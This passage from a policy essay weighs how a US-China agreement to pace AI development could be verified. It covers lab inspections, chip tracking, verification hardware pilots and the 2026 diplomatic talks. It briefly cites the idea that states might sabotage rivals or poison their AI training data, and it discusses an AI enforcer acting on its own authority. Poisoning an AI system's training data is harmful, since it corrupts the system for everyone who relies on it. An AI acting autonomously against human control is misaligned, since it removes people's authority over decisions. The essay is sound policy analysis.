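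Protecting secrets is the larger obstacle. Choussat and Khoja argue that inspection would give away less than it appears to, because AI companies already leak. Employees change jobs, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on office messaging systems, and a state can bribe insiders or hack the network. This is a fair point about algorithms, but partial, uncertain theft is much less useful to a rival than permission to read the whole code base, and a data centre may also hold the work of military customers. Choussat and Khoja's comparison with warheads is also limited, because an inspector who reads a laboratory's code learns how to build the model, whereas counting missiles reveals only how many there are.

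METR's visit to Anthropic was about as friendly as an inspection can be. The company agreed to it, and the inspectors did not work for a rival. Even so, METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the team had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. A Chinese inspector would report to the country where many of those developers are. The result was also imprecise. After 11 weeks, METR's highest estimate of the acceleration was more than two and a half times its lowest, so a treaty that limited the pace of research would need a better measure than anyone has yet.

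Hidden projects remain a problem for every version of inspection by people. Choussat and Khoja would trace chips mainly through the producers' own records, much as in AI 2040, but some of those records would be in China. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes US treasury secretary Scott Bessent on a lack of Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200 chips while China builds its own. Bessent thinks Chinese chips are probably many years behind, but Nvidia's records don't include them, and American auditors would need access to Chinese factories to count them.

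Choussat and Khoja think that if either country refused or expelled inspectors, the other could still slow it down with export controls, sabotage of suppliers, or poisoned training data. That threat might strengthen deterrence, but it would also make a jointly trained AI inspector harder to trust, since each country would know that the other had been preparing to poison data.

Premise 2 therefore seems false for treaties based on counting chips and approving large training runs. For treaties that restrict research, it is true only if governments refuse to give a rival's human inspectors nearly complete access. They would probably refuse today, but a serious accident might change their minds faster than any improvement in AI inspectors would.

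### What companies and governments have begun

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Choussat and Khoja report that OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the message. It does not commit anyone to using the tools to slow down.

Some of those tools are at the pilot stage. Amodo describes its own rack and the work of Lucid Computing, a start-up that has fitted verification instruments to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team tries to defeat the instruments, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures. A rival would want to see this kind of testing, but would also want to take part. Amodo gives three examples of claims to verify: that a set of chips is running models and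 not training them, that the model in use has passed certain tests, and that training follows agreed code and data. Instruments could confirm all of these without judging anybody's intentions, so the pilots are evidence about when the equipment will be ready, but hardly any evidence about when an AI will be able to judge vague rules.

The governments are at an earlier stage. Chinese and American officials held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Chinese commerce ministry's spokesman listed points of agreement on tariffs and trade, but on AI said only that the dialogue had taken place. The two governments agreed to further talks and an incident channel later that month, when Xi Jinping visited Washington. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue because "super intelligence"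 is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's state news agency, Xinhua, calls them a dialogue on artificial intelligence in *Urgent* (2026). Both accounts put the next round in November.

The dialogue has produced little in public since then. IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said the two sides had talked at a technical level and had nothing to announce. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week later the November round had not yet taken place, and that public statements did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. Neither government appears to have announced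 a result from the round.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that might stifle AI, and Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, but Bessent told reporters the next day that the leaders had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. AsiaOne also quotes Bessent's view that American laboratories need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and reports that Washington had tightened its chip controls that week.

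The military understanding would be very hard to verify, because an inspector who saw a signature on an order could not tell whether a person had weighed the decision or merely approved what a machine proposed. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea of a joint enforcer, since an AI that disabled an aggressor's weapons on its own authority would be doing the kind of thing that, by Bessent's account, both leaders want to reserve for people.

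Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* suggests that bureaucratic capacity may be a more immediate constraint on the talks than mistrust, because the dialogue involves many agencies with overlapping mandates. The same agencies would have to organise a year of joint testing, which neither government has yet proposed. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
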